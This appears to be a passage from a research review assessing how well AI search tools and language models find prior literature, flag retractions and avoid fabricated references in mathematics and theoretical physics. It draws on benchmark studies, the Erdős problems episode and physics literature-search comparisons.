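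With rates this low, small errors in the method can easily produce more false alarms than there are fabricated references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the references in its 50 surveys were fabricated. Most of these came from faults in how the software extracted and classified the citations, and the corrected figure was about 0.14%. In the computing-education check, 464 references looked suspicious, but a cautious manual review confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers.

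Counts at individual venues are smaller but also show a rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one hallucinated reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. At the main conference in the computing-education check, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

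### Real papers that journals have retracted

A retracted paper can pass all of these checks because it exists and its title, authors and DOI can be correct. But the journal has withdrawn it, and nobody should rely on its findings. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 to see whether they would detect retractions. The researchers used 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

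For each article, the testers asked every tool five questions. In the first two, they gave only keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles. In the third, they gave the article's title and authors and asked for a summary. In the fourth, they asked whether the article had been retracted, and in the fifth, they asked why. They asked all five questions twice.

| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles cited in overviews without a warning |
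|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 (20%) |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 (47%) | 6 (40%) |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) |
| Perplexity | 5 (33%) | 6 (40%) |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 (40%) |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 (40%) |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 (53%) |

The last three, which are tools for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on databases that don't regularly add new retraction notices. When each question was asked again, the two answers got different marks for 2 of 75 questions with ChatGPT 4 and for 19 of 75 with Consensus.

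The scoring was strict in counting an answer as wrong if it called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning a retraction. It was lenient in the overview, where a tool made no error if it failed to find the retracted article, so a low figure in the last column could simply mean a weak search. The fifth question gives away the answer to the fourth, although it comes afterwards. The ranking of the tools is uncertain because the test used only 15 articles, 13 of them medical. Paid or newer versions could do better.

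Someone checking whether a claim is new needs the search tool to show a retracted paper and mark it as retracted. The paper may still be the first to state the claim, and the reason for its retraction may reveal a mistake that a new proof has to avoid.

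## How well do the tools find known results in mathematics?

In the best controlled test so far, a search engine built for theorems placed the right theorem among its first 20 results 45% of the time. Two general chatbots scored 20% and 27%. All three systems date from late 2025 or early 2026. Language models have also found forgotten solutions to many of Paul Erdős's problems, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

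### A search engine for single theorems

Google Scholar and arXiv's own search return whole papers, while TheoremSearch, which Alexander and colleagues released in early 2026, returns individual statements. It holds 9.2 million statements, almost all from arXiv, with a few from sources such as ProofWiki, an online encyclopedia of proofs. Lemmas are the largest group, at 3.3 million, and searches by title and abstract tend to miss them.

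To build the index, the team's software extracted each statement from its paper's LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to type formulas. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight language model, then wrote a short description of the statement in plain English, leaving out symbols and proof details. The engine searches by embedding and takes about three seconds to return the statements whose descriptions are closest to a user's query. The index cost roughly $6,000 to build, including $4,000 for the descriptions.

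Search works much better when the team embeds the descriptions instead of the raw LaTeX. With one small embedding model, this raised the share of queries with the right theorem among the first 20 results from 9.0% to 25.2%.

One reason is that embedding models handle dense notation poorly, while mathematicians usually search in words. One user of TheoremSearch wanted to confirm that a smooth variety over a separably closed field k always has a point with coordinates in k. A paper might write the conclusion as X(k) ≠ ∅, which shares no words with "has a point". Notation is also partly arbitrary, so another paper might call the variety V instead of X.

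A theorem may also depend on definitions from earlier in the paper, which the model can use if it is given more than the theorem statement. In a trial on 7,356 statements, giving DeepSeek the paper's opening section as well raised Hit@20 from 73.7% to 76.3%, a difference of only a few queries. Switching the model that wrote the descriptions from DeepSeek to Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger effect, raising Hit@20 from 73.7% to 84.2% under the same conditions.

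TheoremSearch's description of a theorem is a summary, so it can omit a hypothesis. The tool shows the original statement next to the description, and the original is the one to compare with a new claim.

### The test with 111 queries

Three research mathematicians described theorems they knew, from memory and without seeing the index. This gave 111 queries, each with one right answer. Alexander and colleagues then compared TheoremSearch with the tools mathematicians already use:

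| System | Right theorem ranked first | Right theorem in first 20 | Right paper in first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 17.1% | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| TheoremSearch with a reranker | 18.9% | 45.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.1% | 27.0% | not given |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 19.8% | not given |
| Google, limited to arXiv | cannot return theorems | cannot return theorems | 37.8% |
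| arXiv's own search | cannot return theorems | cannot return theorems | 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro was as good as the basic version of TheoremSearch at putting the right theorem first, but TheoremSearch did better when lower-ranked results were also counted. The chatbots tended to list several theorems from the same paper in a row, so Gemini's answers covered about 11 different papers per query, compared with 17 for TheoremSearch. A specialised engine therefore helps most if the user is willing to read twenty theorem statements.

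Even then, it missed more than half of the theorems. The team had checked that all of them were in the index, so the search itself had failed to find them. A researcher with a new claim has no guarantee that a matching result is in the index, so the success rate in real use could be lower.

The test is small. A score of 45.0% means 50 queries out of 111, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

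1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 111) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, because the theorems came from only 65 papers by a small number of authors. Algebraic geometry was the main subject of 47 of those papers, while number theory and combinatorics had one each. The scores could be quite different in those fields.

The comparison may also favour TheoremSearch somewhat. It searched only arXiv statements, where all the answers were, while the chatbots had the whole web to search and had to give the right theorem number. The team also seems to have used some of the same queries to choose its models and prompts. But TheoremSearch's lead of 20 queries over Gemini is probably too large for these advantages to explain fully.

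Theorem-level search helped one user who needed a citable proof of a structure theorem for abelian p-Lie algebras. A book credited the theorem to a 1967 work by Seligman, but the user skimmed that work's hundred or so pages several times without finding the proof. Given a one-sentence description, TheoremSearch returned the desired statement, Theorem 2.7 of a 2009 paper, as its first result.

### Older literature

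arXiv dates from 1991, so TheoremSearch has little from before then. Matlas, which Ju and colleagues released in April 2026, fills part of the gap. It holds 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers, published between 1826 and 2025, and from 1,900 textbooks.

Matlas also differs in that it adds the necessary definitions to each statement before embedding it. For example, a theorem such as "every good set is finite" can't be interpreted without the paper's definition of "good". For each document, a language model records which statements depend on which earlier ones. It then writes in the definitions, starting with the statements that depend on no others and continuing to those that build on them.

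Ju and colleagues report no retrieval scores, so their work doesn't show whether expanding statements works better than summarising them. Matlas has papers dating back to 1826, but not necessarily most of what mathematicians have published since then. Its papers come from 180 journals, which the team chose by counting how often the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cited their articles from 2007 to 2021, so a journal that closed in 1950 can't qualify. The team also obtained only some of the papers from the journals it chose.

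A small check by Porto in July 2026 suggests that these gaps matter. He collected arXiv papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. Twelve of the withdrawal notices named the earlier work. Porto searched for each work by name in TheoremSearch and Matlas, and found none of them in either. Most were from before 1991, including a result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. Porto considers a name search more forgiving than a search by statement, but both engines were built to match statements, so he may have missed a work or two that they contain.

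Another of his searches found a match for the wrong result. The withdrawn paper had two results. Its author had credited the first to an earlier work, and withdrew the paper because Hardy and Littlewood had proved the second. The search returned the work that the author had already credited, not Hardy and Littlewood's proof.

Some results are in neither journals nor preprints. First Proof, a challenge in early 2026, asked AI systems to prove unpublished results. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer contributed a problem, forgetting that a partial proof was on his website. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the Wayback Machine had archived it, and the solution soon surfaced. A theorem index built from papers would miss that page, though a web search could reach it.

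### Without a search tool, and with newer models

Turnstile Labs' *MARS* (Math Artifact Retrieval Scoring) tests whether a model can identify papers chosen at random from arXiv. A language model takes a theorem from each paper and writes the kinds of query a mathematician might type. Some state the theorem almost exactly. Others drop a condition or change a technical term, as someone who misremembered the theorem might, and the vaguest give only the general topic. The model being tested must name the paper from the query.

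In the first runs, GPT-5 had no web access, and in more than 100 trials it apparently never had the right paper among its top five suggestions. This preliminary result shows that a model's memory is of little use for finding ordinary papers, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 does with search.

No theorem-search scores seem to be available yet for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These models would probably score higher than the chatbots in the table above, since they are much better at mathematics and at running long searches, but how much higher is unknown.

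### The Erdős problems and what "open" means

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. He put the list online mainly for his own convenience, according to the August 2026 Quanta Magazine article *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them labelled "open".

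On Bloom's site the label means that he doesn't know of a solution, though many people took it to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Bubeck and colleagues add that, in practice, at least one professional mathematician has usually searched the internet for a solution without success. That can be weak evidence that the problem is unsolved. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students. He eventually found a 1976 paper that solved it, unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

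In October 2025, Sawhney thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 every problem labelled "open", with the same instructions each time. They provided a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They also used GPT-5 to filter the answers.

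GPT-5's search found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. Bubeck and colleagues found the references generally accurate and easy to verify. They saw no case where GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Half of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, but anyone can check the ten published solutions.

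In OpenAI's first announcement, Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because GPT-5 had only located existing papers that he didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

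The trouble came partly from the phrase "found solutions", which can mean finding a proof or finding a paper that contains one. Finding existing papers was still useful. At the time, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, thought the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was for tedious work such as literature searches.

### What the Google DeepMind study found, and the cost of checking

Two months later, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's task was to solve the problems, and it could do this with a new argument or by pointing to the literature. Its own checking step kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians then graded them:

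| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous | 12 |

In the January 2026 version of the study, five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. According to the abstract, all eight were resolved by identifying those earlier solutions, but Aletheia itself pointed to the literature for only five (problems 333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105). It produced its own solutions to the other three (397, 659 and 1089), and human auditors later found that these problems had already been solved.

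Press reports have blurred this distinction. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. Scientific American credits Gemini, the model behind Aletheia, with finding that remark, but Feng and colleagues list the problem among those where humans found the earlier solution. The overall split has also changed, and by August 2026 Quanta Magazine was reporting four new solutions and nine old ones.

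Checking the answers took a lot of expert time, though the study doesn't give the hours. Most of the initial graders weren't specialists in the relevant areas, so they worked quickly to cut the list to 27 candidates. The team's specialists then examined those and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new. People reviewed more than 200 answers to obtain five literature finds, or about 42 answers per find. The output of a tool that only finds papers should take less time to check, since a reader can open the paper and see whether the theorem is there.

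The study also gives a rough idea of how much GPT-5 missed in the autumn. The eight problems with earlier solutions are all numbered 1105 or lower, so they were probably on Bloom's list when Sawhney and Sellke went through it. If so, at least 18 of the "open" problems already had solutions in the literature, and GPT-5 found ten of them, a recall of at most 56%. The true figure could be much lower, because nobody knows how many other solutions in old journals remain unfound.

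### Literature finds and new proofs

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found that solution about three weeks earlier, but its results were not yet public. Barreto asked the site's users to put more effort into literature searches.

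By 4 January, he and Price had a GPT-5.2 Pro solution to problem 728, and this one held up better. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one to this problem and found none.

In early 2026, Scientific American put the number of Erdős problems that AI had helped move to "solved" since October at about 100, most of them through literature search. A more detailed breakdown comes from a wiki that Tao set up to track AI's contributions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the problems in each category, using data up to 30 June 2026. These are the categories that involve searching or solving:

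| Kind of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| Humans and AI working together, with a significant human part | 116 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 77 |
| Mostly AI, with no comparable literature identified | 57 |
| Mostly AI, building on literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Mostly AI, with comparable literature identified afterwards | 24 |

The literature-search row includes searches that found only related work, and a problem can have several kinds of contribution. Volunteers compile the wiki, so it isn't a systematic sample.

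In the last row's 81 cases, AI produced a result more or less alone and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand. People later found some in 24 of those cases, or about 30%. They may find more, since a search of old journals is never really finished. These later finds are a reason to search the literature before announcing a model's solution.

Earlier solutions to Erdős problems are easy to overlook because many of the problems have no wider consequences. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that solutions to obscure ones often go unnoticed. Such a solution rarely merits its own journal paper, and later work rarely cites it.

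By mid-2026, AI was also producing important new proofs. In May, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. This was the kind of result Weil had described, but better. In August, OpenAI released solutions by a model called Astra to ten more open problems, three of them posed by Erdős. Liu notes that all ten came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

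These successes don't show how well the same models search. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), for example, is a test from September with 68 open conjectures that its designers chose for their interest and difficulty. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved or disproved two of them, on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models settled none. Each success required a proof that passed a computer check, so a model would have scored nothing for locating an old paper.

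### A match across vocabularies

The link between ratio covers and Pareto sets, which GPT-5 supplied in August 2025, is probably the clearest example of a tool matching a claim to work in a distant field. The theorem came from statistics. Zhivotovskiy and his coauthors were studying mixtures of d known probability densities f₁, …, f_d:

p_θ(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + … + θ_d f_d(x)

The weights θ are unknown and lie in a convex set K. Suppose another set of weights φ satisfies θⱼ ≤ αφⱼ for every j. Multiplying by the densities and summing gives p_θ(x) ≤ αp_φ(x) for every x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one density approximates another, is then at most log α. The theorem guarantees that a short list of such φ exists, and by this bound the list can stand in for every mixture in K.

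Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had something quite different in mind in 2000. They were looking at choices with several goals, where each option has a score on every goal. They wanted a short list of options such that, for anything else on offer, some option on the list is at least as good on every goal, up to a factor of 1 + ε. If θ holds the scores of an arbitrary option and φ those of an option on the list, this is

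θⱼ ≤ (1 + ε)φⱼ for every j

which is the same inequality with α = 1 + ε.

The proof is short enough to check by hand. Suppose all the scores lie between 1/R and R. For small ε, dividing that range into intervals whose ends differ by a factor of 1 + ε takes about 2 log R / ε intervals. Doing this for each of the d goals divides the space of scores into boxes, and one option from each occupied box gives a list that works. The list can be made shorter by leaving the last goal's range undivided. Among the options that fall in the same intervals for the first d − 1 goals, it's enough to keep the one with the highest last score, which leaves on the order of (log R / ε)^(d−1) entries.

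A keyword search for "density estimation" or "convex sets" would probably not find this paper. GPT-5 had the theorem and a paragraph of context, and Zhivotovskiy asked it for similar quantitative results in different areas, naming geometry and statistics. The paper it highlighted belongs to neither area, but the two works share the form of a definition, and GPT-5 found the match despite the different wording. Zhivotovskiy and his coauthors had expected to need luck and several experts to find connections like this.

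This is only a single success, though, which one of the theorem's authors chose to write about. He made the test reasonably clean by using a result that wasn't public yet and repeating the query in a fresh session. But there's no record of how often similar queries fail, so the case shows that GPT-5 could make such a match in 2025, but not how reliably.

### Why famous open problems flatter the tools

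Erdős problems are unusually convenient to search for because they are already stated precisely, and Bloom has chosen the most sensible reading where Erdős was ambiguous. Sawhney and Sellke could paste in the statement, but a researcher in the middle of a project may have only a half-formed lemma in private notation, with hypotheses that could still change.

A matching result is also easy to recognise. Problem 1043 is the question of whether a certain line always exists, so a paper with a counterexample settles it. Most searches for prior work instead turn up papers that prove a special case or use a similar method under other assumptions, and someone then has to decide how much of the claim is still new.

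Publicity also makes the tools look more successful, because people remember the ten solutions that GPT-5 located but not that it searched for nearly 700. For most of the rest, it's impossible to tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. The subject matter probably helps too, since most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas.

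The advantage is limited. Even with Bloom's editing, 50 of Aletheia's 63 correct answers addressed something other than what Erdős intended. Often this happened because a technical term had two legitimate meanings and Aletheia hadn't seen the site's page of conventions. An ordinary claim with no such page must be easier to misread.

*Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to everyday research. It used 200 places in published proofs where the author relies on a theorem from another source. The model was given the general setting and up to five passages from before that point, but not the citation. It had to work out what kind of theorem was missing, find one and name a source for it. Any theorem that filled the gap counted, even if the author had used a different one.

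Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the seven models, with 14 successes out of 200 (7.0%). GPT-5.2 had six (3.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro had four (2.0%). The models often found real theorems that didn't fill the gap in the proof. In 83 cases, Grok 4 returned a statement that its source supported, but only seven of those statements filled the gap. The rest were typically true and on the right subject, but needed an assumption that the proof didn't provide or had too weak a conclusion.

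Each model could run only one Google Scholar query and open one paper per gap, whereas a deep research agent might search twenty times. The scores would surely rise if the models could search and read more. A language model marked the answers. A person reviewed 42 answers that it had marked as successes and that used a different source from the author's, and found that three were wrong.

More searching wouldn't fix every failure. In another version of the test, Lyu and colleagues gave the models the paper that the original author had cited, whenever they could obtain it. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, but it found a usable theorem in only nine of 71 cases (12.7%).

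## How well do they find earlier work in theoretical physics?

Physics has nothing like Bloom's list of Erdős problems, so there is much less evidence on whether the tools can match a theoretical claim to an earlier paper. The most detailed physics test so far looked at choosing background reading for a new project, which is a related but different task. Three tools from mid-2025 each found fewer than 10% of the papers that physicists had chosen, although the physicists judged many of the tools' other suggestions relevant.

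### Eight projects, searched by people and by AI

In mid-2025, Hell, Vovk and colleagues ran two literature searches in parallel for each of eight research projects. They published the results in July 2026 in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*. Most of the projects involve astronomical data, simulations or instruments, and the most theoretical one is about massive Yang–Mills fields.

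For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic searched in the usual way and listed up to 50 of the most important papers. These experts also wrote at most three sentences on the project's background and at most three on its goal. Other students with no experience of the projects put those sentences into a fixed prompt for ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which could search the web. The prompt asked for at most 50 refereed papers in four categories: reviews, highly cited papers, recent results and other relevant work. The experts then marked the suggestions they considered irrelevant.

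The experts chose 194 papers in total, and the three tools returned 701:

| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers returned | 219 | 157 | 325 |
| On the expert's list | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Relevant, but not on the expert's list | 118 | 119 | 157 |
| Irrelevant | 84 | 20 | 157 |

Hell and colleagues measure the overlap as a share of the two lists combined. For ChatGPT-4o, the combined list has 219 + 194 − 17 = 396 papers, so the overlap is 17/396, or 4.3%. The overlap is 5.4% for Deep Research and 2.2% for Gemini.

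ChatGPT-4o found 8.8% of the experts' 194 papers (17/194), Deep Research found 9.3% (18/194) and Gemini found 5.7% (11/194). These recall figures are higher than the overlap figures because overlap also counts a tool's extra papers in the denominator. For example, if two lists of 100 papers share 50, recall is 50% but overlap is only 33% (50/150).

The counting rule also lowers both figures. A paper counted as shared only if the expert and the tool had put it in the same category, so a paper that one called "recent" and the other "highly cited" counted as two papers. The effect seems to be small. Under this rule, 655 of the tools' references were not on the experts' lists. When Hell and colleagues later checked the references for errors, they ignored the categories, and the number fell by 14 to 641. Some of those 14 were papers that a tool had listed twice. Even if all 14 were matches that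 the rule had missed, no tool's recall would be above 12%.

Recall was better for highly cited papers than for recent ones. Deep Research found 12 of the experts' 51 highly cited papers, but only 6 of their 102 recent ones. The other two tools also found only 6 or 7 of the recent papers. This is a bad sign for novelty checks, because a researcher worried about being scooped most needs the recent papers.

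Of the papers each tool returned, 13% were irrelevant for Deep Research, 38% for ChatGPT-4o and 48% for Gemini. Hell and colleagues report only 6% for Deep Research, but that is again a share of the combined list.

The best argument for using these tools is that they found relevant papers the experts did not list. Deep Research found 119 such papers, along with 20 irrelevant ones. The experts may have known about some of the 119 and left them out, because they listed only the papers they considered most important. The same experts judged the relevance of the tools' suggestions, which Hell and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

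### Errors in the references

Hell and colleagues checked the title, first author, year and journal of the 641 references that the experts hadn't found:

| Tool | References checked | All details correct | Metadata mismatch | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 46 (23%) | 149 (76%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 108 (78%) | 31 (22%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 57 (19%) | 228 (75%) | 21 (7%) |
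| All three | 641 | 211 (33%) | 408 (64%) | 22 (3%) |

Nearly all the papers seem to exist, but two-thirds of the references contain an error. The team could compare 399 of the mismatched references field by field. The most common error was the first author, which was wrong in 306 of them, and more than half had exactly two wrong fields. One would expect this pattern from tools that can search but fill gaps from memory.

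The method probably makes some references look worse than they are and others better. The team looked up each DOI first and compared the reference with the paper that DOI led to. A reference with the right title and author but the wrong DOI would therefore seem to have several wrong fields. An invented paper with a working DOI for some other paper would count as a metadata mismatch, not a fabrication. All four fields disagreed in 54 references, and some of these could be inventions, so the true fabrication rate may be somewhat above 3%.

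### The massive Yang–Mills project

Yang–Mills fields are generalisations of the electromagnetic field that also interact with themselves. The project asks whether fields of this kind, with a mass added, could have driven inflation, a period of very rapid expansion in the early universe. (It's unrelated to the AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, the subject of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.)

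Hell and colleagues repeated this search with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026. It returned 44 papers, all with correct reference details, but only four were among the 14 the expert had chosen, a recall of 29%. A year earlier, ChatGPT-4o had also found four of the 14, in a list of 37 distinct papers. The models had two of their four in common, so together they found six of the 14.

On this project, a year of progress fixed the references but didn't bring the choice of papers closer to the expert's. This is only one project, and Hell and colleagues don't report how many of the other 40 papers the expert considered relevant, so the newer list could still be much more useful than the older one.

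The expert's list favoured foundational work on massive and massless Yang–Mills fields, while both models stayed close to inflation. Hell and colleagues see this as a general pattern, in which the tools follow a project's keywords and people search more widely. The prompt may partly explain the difference. One motivation for the project was a recent result that massive Yang–Mills theory turns smoothly into the massless theory as the mass shrinks to zero. The study's outline of the project mentions this result, but the prompt leaves it out and begins with mechanisms for inflation.

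The models have since become much better at physics itself. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them, but the test didn't measure how well it searches the literature.

### Is an expert's list a fair standard?

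If a tool and an expert choose different papers, the tool isn't necessarily wrong. In a test on 250 computer science papers, Sahu and colleagues found that only 51% of the papers' own citations were at least moderately relevant. For AI-ranked lists of the same length, the two best methods scored 86% and 88%. People were also about 2.5 times as likely as these methods to cite their own work or that of a direct co-author (5.1% of citations compared with about 2%).

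This is weaker evidence against human lists than it looks. The ratings came from a single language model that was given only the title and abstract of each cited paper, and nobody compared them with human ratings. The ranking methods used the same information, so they had an advantage on this measure. Many of the low-scoring citations had a good purpose, such as crediting the software or standard algorithm that a paper used. Such a model might well give low scores to the expert's field-theory papers in the Yang–Mills project, although they could be what a newcomer to the project most needs. Citations of co-authors scored no lower than the rest, so favouring colleagues doesn't explain why so many human citations seemed irrelevant.

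The physicists' lists also differ from ordinary reference lists because they include only the papers an expert considered most important for a project. The bigger problem is that each project had only one expert, so there is no second expert's list to help judge whether an overlap of 5% is unusually low.

A low overlap might not mean that either list is poor. Suppose a topic has 300 equally useful papers and two people each pick 25 at random. They will share about two papers on average (25 × 25 / 300), an overlap of roughly 4%, and both lists will be good. The experts' lists had 24 papers on average, and the tools found many more relevant ones, so the example is plausible. The two ChatGPT models also shared only seven papers in the Yang–Mills project, an overlap of about 9%.

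But experts don't pick papers at random, and a good tool should find any that are essential. Even Deep Research missed 39 of the 51 highly cited ones. The fairest standard is that a good search should include most of the papers on the experts' lists, though the lists aren't a complete set of right answers. By that standard, the mid-2025 tools could usefully add to a physicist's search but couldn't replace it.

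### Background reading and matching a claim

Choosing background reading is a different task from matching a claim. Hell and colleagues asked in their prompt for papers relevant to a project, and hundreds of papers may fit that description. A researcher checking a claim would ask something narrower, such as whether anyone has shown that a massive Yang–Mills field can drive inflation for long enough. One paper could settle that question, and finding it would be enough even if the tool missed everything else on the expert's list. A tool could also return 50 excellent background papers without including that one.

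The two tasks also need different judgments, because a background paper only has to be useful, while a match has to affect how much of the claim is new. Models can confuse the two. Zyskind (2026) found in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* that six leading models, when answering questions about language-model research, often presented related papers as if they had nearly answered an open question.

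Checking a whole project at once makes this worse, because earlier work may cover only one of its claims. Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting one contribution from earlier work into each of 100 research proposals. Their claim-by-claim checker classed 91 as partly new, while the best existing checker classed 76 that way. A physicist would probably do better to submit the central equation or prediction as its own query than to describe the project and ask whether it is new.

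### A search engine for high-energy physics

*Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (Kumar and Kumar, October 2026) comes closer to testing this. It describes a search system for about 250,000 arXiv papers on particle phenomenology (which connects theory to experiments) and high-energy astrophysics. The system indexes titles and abstracts, combines embedding search with BM25 keyword search by reciprocal rank fusion, and then uses a reranker.

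To test the system, a language model (Llama 4 Maverick) read each of more than 2,000 phenomenology abstracts and wrote three questions about it. One question tested a specific claim, one asked about the main findings and one was deliberately vague. The system then had to find the original paper. These are its Hit@10 scores:

| Type of question | Embeddings only | With keyword search added | With reranker as well |
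|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | 39.1% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Main findings | 38.1% | 83.6% | 92.3% |
| Vague | 10.0% | 30.0% | 42.2% |

A score of 95.8% is excellent, but the questions share much of their wording with the abstracts. According to one abstract, an electron electric dipole moment just below the limit of current experiments would point to new physics at or above the electroweak scale, the energy at which the electromagnetic and weak forces merge. The matching question is whether such a dipole moment necessarily implies new physics at or above the electroweak scale. Few researchers would happen to phrase a claim so much like the earlier paper. The large gain from keyword search also suggests that the score depended heavily on shared words. When mathematicians tested TheoremSearch with queries written from memory, its Hit@20 was only 45%.

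Vague questions scored low partly because only one answer counted, even for a question with many good answers, such as how precision measurements can reveal new physics. Still, the scores suggest that a precise claim is much easier to search for than a general topic, at least when the wording is similar.

After the search, a small model (Gemma 4) chooses the most relevant of the top 100 papers and writes a short report from their abstracts. Its choices changed a lot when Kumar and Kumar shuffled the list, so they ran it on seven different orderings and kept every paper it chose at least once. Anyone who gives a chatbot a long list of candidates could do the same. Kumar and Kumar checked one of the reports, on a topic one of them specialises in, and found that the cited papers supported every statement.

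The index leaves out much of theoretical physics. It includes papers on formal theory or the foundations of quantum mechanics only if they are also listed under one of the two chosen fields, and it lacks work from before arXiv.

### Known results in individual cases

There seems to be no detailed public account of a tool matching a claim in theoretical physics to a forgotten paper, as GPT-5 did in mathematics with ratio covers and Pareto sets. The same GPT-5 report includes a black hole example, but this was a calculation rather than a literature search, because GPT-5 Pro had no access to Alex Lupsasca's paper on the result. Lupsasca had recently found three unexpected symmetries in an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, and wanted to see whether GPT-5 Pro could find them too. Bubeck and colleagues report that it first answered, wrongly, that the equation had only trivial symmetries,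 then derived all three after solving a simpler version of the problem without a black hole.

The best-documented dispute over earlier work concerns Stephen Hsu's *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Physics Letters B, 2025). In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu says that GPT-5 proposed the paper's main idea. The paper is about whether quantum mechanics can be made nonlinear without violating relativity. In nonlinear versions, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system changes over time, depends on the system's current state.

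Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the real obstacle 35 years earlier. His version of their argument uses two distant people, Alice and Bob, who share a pair of particles whose spins are always opposite. Suppose Bob's particle has the Hamiltonian

H = λ⟨Z⟩Z

where Z is the spin of Bob's particle (+1 for up, −1 for down), ⟨Z⟩ is its average in the current state and λ is a constant. At first, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ = 0 and the Hamiltonian is zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's must be down. Now ⟨Z⟩ = −1 and the Hamiltonian is −λZ. Alice's measurement has instantly changed how Bob's particle behaves, however far away it is.

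GPT-5's criterion instead checks whether the order matters when a quantum field is moved forward in time in two separate regions. Oppenheim found that this tests whether the Hamiltonian is local, meaning that it's built from quantities at single points. So a local nonlinear theory passes even though it has the problem with Alice and Bob, and some nonlocal theories fail even though they are linear.

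Hsu's reference list includes both Gisin and Polchinski, so he didn't miss the earlier papers. He acknowledges using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max partly to explore related work, but doesn't say which references they supplied. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim complains that the paper cites the two earlier works without explaining what the new criterion adds to them. If he is right, the missing step was working out how the old result affects the new claim.

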